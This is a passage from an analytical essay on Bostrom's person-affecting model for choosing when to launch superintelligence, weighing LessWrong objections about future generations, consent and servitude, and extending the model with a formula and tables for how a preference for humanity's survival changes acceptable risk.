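Another LessWrong commenter objected that Bostrom's calculation omits many things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said his paper discusses concern for family. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thought these wishes roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world by explaining it. He said the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis of which launch date would minimise existential risk.

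This last answer seems to me the weakest. The woman of seventy who wants humanity to continue already exists, so a person-affecting view that counts preferences has to count this one along with her wish for a longer life. It needs no impersonal analysis to do so. Bostrom could leave the preference out on the ground that satisfying it would not make her better off, though that is disputed. But then he would have told her only which date is best for her welfare, and she might reasonably want a different one. His point about grandmothers doesn't help either, because it covers only relatives who are already alive. None of his models gives any weight to a wish that her grandchildren have grandchildren.

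A second objection starts from one of Bostrom's notes, which allows the risk in his models to stand for the expected share of people who die. The commenter compares two deals:

| Deal | What happens | Each person's chance of 1,400 years | Chance that humanity continues |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | 97% chance that everyone dies, 3% chance that everyone lives | 3% | 3% |
| Second | 97% of people, chosen at random, certainly die | 3% | close to 100% |

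In the second deal, 240 million people survive and can have descendants. The commenter finds this deal horrible, as most people would, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse. The living have the same prospects in both deals, but the second is far more likely to leave a world with people in it. This is a new form of Parfit's comparison between near-extinction and extinction.

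Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good. Egalitarians might also object to the second deal, he said, because it leaves some people with vastly more life than others. These are good reasons to reject the second deal, but they don't give someone who wants humanity to last a reason to accept the first.

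A different critic applied the same reasoning to an earlier generation. In the critic's example, everyone in the year 1300 has 40 years left to live, and someone discovers an elixir with a 5 per cent chance of giving them all 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of ending humanity. Drinking it would raise their life expectancy from 40 years to 70, so according to the first model they should drink it. If they had, we would almost certainly never have existed, but from their point of view we were contingent people. A presentist can accept that they should drink it, and say that we would have lost nothing. Someone who thinks they should have left the elixir alone has to give weight to later lives or to the continuation of humanity.

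Some of the gaps have nothing to do with future generations. In Bostrom's models, the worst outcome of a launch is death, but several commenters feared that a few powerful people might use AI to hold everyone else in servitude forever. Such lives could also last 1,400 years. If they were as bad as the lives after a successful launch are good, moving a percentage point of probability from success to servitude would do twice as much damage as moving it from success to extinction. A presentist would count this harm, so leaving it out is a flaw in the models, not in presentism.

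In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom counts well-being instead of what people want. He guesses that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would think the question mad. He thinks it would be unattractively paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their own interests. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

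Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but analysing the risks beforehand is still useful, and the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. That is fair, but the comparison with surgery makes consent look simpler than it is. A patient risks only her own life, whereas a launch would expose everyone at the same time, including an 80-year-old who would accept a 36 per cent risk and a 20-year-old who would accept almost none.

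### Whether people behave as if they care

Much of the argument on LessWrong was about how strongly existing people care whether humanity continues. One critic thought it obvious that they care a great deal, citing climate policy, which is made decades ahead, and plans for nuclear waste, which cover centuries. The critic was also confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

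The other side pointed to falling birth rates and to people's continued use of cheap fossil fuels despite concern about the climate. Bostrom said that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. He suggested that they may even be making future generations worse off on balance by running up debts to pay for present consumption. The critic replied that caring less about future people than about those alive now is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life.

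The critic is right about that difference, and it weakens most of the evidence on both sides. People who won't give up cheap fuel may be unwilling to make their descendants somewhat richer or safer, but they aren't choosing whether to have descendants. A couple who decide against children can still hope that other couples will have them. Careful plans for nuclear waste don't show a wish for humanity to go on, since someone who accepts the Asymmetry also has a reason not to poison whoever comes later. The infertility case is the most relevant, but it shows only what politicians would probably say, and they could say it without giving anything up. It seems safe to conclude that many people would give up something for humanity to continue, but the effect on the launch date depends on how much.

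### Adding a preference for humanity to continue

Bostrom's first model needs only a small change to include this preference. He doesn't make the change, so the figures below are this report's own illustration.

Suppose each living person values humanity's continuation as much as *W* extra years of her own life. She values an AI-only future at a share *s* of that amount, so *s* is 0 if such a future is worth no more to her than an empty one, and 1 if it is worth as much as a human one. Suppose also that humanity is certain to survive if nobody launches. Her two prospects, in years, are then:

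- **No launch:** 40 + *W*
- **Launch now:** (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *W*) + *x* × *sW*

The second is larger if

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + (1 − *s*)*W*)

| *W* | Limit if *s* = 0 | Limit if *s* = 0.5 | Limit if *s* = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 40 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| 1,360 | 49% | 65% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 21% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 97% |

The formula doesn't count the welfare of any future person. A trillion happy descendants affect it only because people alive now want there to be descendants. Yet someone who uses it can be nearly as cautious as a total utilitarian if she wants there to be descendants strongly enough and sees no value in an AI-only future. The formula takes each person's *s* as given, so it doesn't address the separate dispute over whether preferring humans to AI systems is a bias.

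The preference for humanity's survival would have to be very strong to change the limit much. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live would die today to make sure that humanity survived. Her commitment is impressive, but it shows only that her *W* is at least 40, and a *W* of 40 barely changes the limit. If her *W* were 10,000, she would give up a year of her life to reduce the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. Some people might do that, but probably not many.

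This result depends on counting every one of the 1,360 extra years in full, which makes it look as if only fanatics would be much more cautious than Bostrom's first model. For someone with ordinary impatience, a preference for humanity's survival can matter a great deal. With discounting at 3 per cent, her remaining life is worth about 18 years and the longer life about 33. If she would still die for humanity, she values its continuation at 18 or more in the same units, so she should refuse to launch unless the risk is below about 28 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if she cared only about her own life.

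The preference also affects how long to wait. The next table again uses undiscounted years and Bostrom's second model, with a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year and *s* set to 0. It assumes that people value humanity's survival whether or not they live to see the launch.

| Starting risk | *W* = 0 | *W* = 1,360 | *W* = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 years |
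| 20% | wait 8 months | wait 7 years | wait 24 years |
| 50% | wait 9 years | wait 17 years | wait 35 years |

Someone with a *W* of 10,000 and a starting risk of 50 per cent would probably die before the launch date she thinks best. In the model, more than half of the people now alive would also die before that date.

The same reasoning applies to Barnett's pause. The 680 million deaths are 8.5 per cent of the population, so each person gives up about 119 expected years by waiting (8.5 per cent of 1,400). In return, the chance of extinction falls by one percentage point, which is worth a hundredth of 1,400 + *W*. The pause is worthwhile for her only if *W* exceeds about 10,500. If it cut the risk by five points instead, a *W* of about 1,000 would be enough.

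The assumption that humanity is safe without superintelligence favours waiting. Suppose instead that there is a 10 per cent chance that something else will end humanity if nobody launches, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. With *W* at 10,000 and *s* at 0, the limit rises from 12 per cent to 21 per cent. For someone who cared only about humanity's survival, the limit would be exactly 10 per cent, because she would launch whenever launching was safer than waiting.

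People who disagree about AI successors will disagree about *s*. The woman of seventy might value AI Flourishing at one half and Disneyland at zero. If she thinks a failed launch is equally likely to lead to either, her average is one quarter. With a *W* of 10,000, her limit is then about 15 per cent. Learning that the machines would be happy could raise it to 21 per cent, but evidence about them could not raise it to 97 per cent unless she came to want their future as much as a human one.

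The engineer prefers an AI-only future to a human one, so his *s* is above 1. If that preference is worth more to him than 40 years of his own life, the formula gives a limit above 100 per cent, which means he would launch even if he knew that launching would kill everyone, including him.
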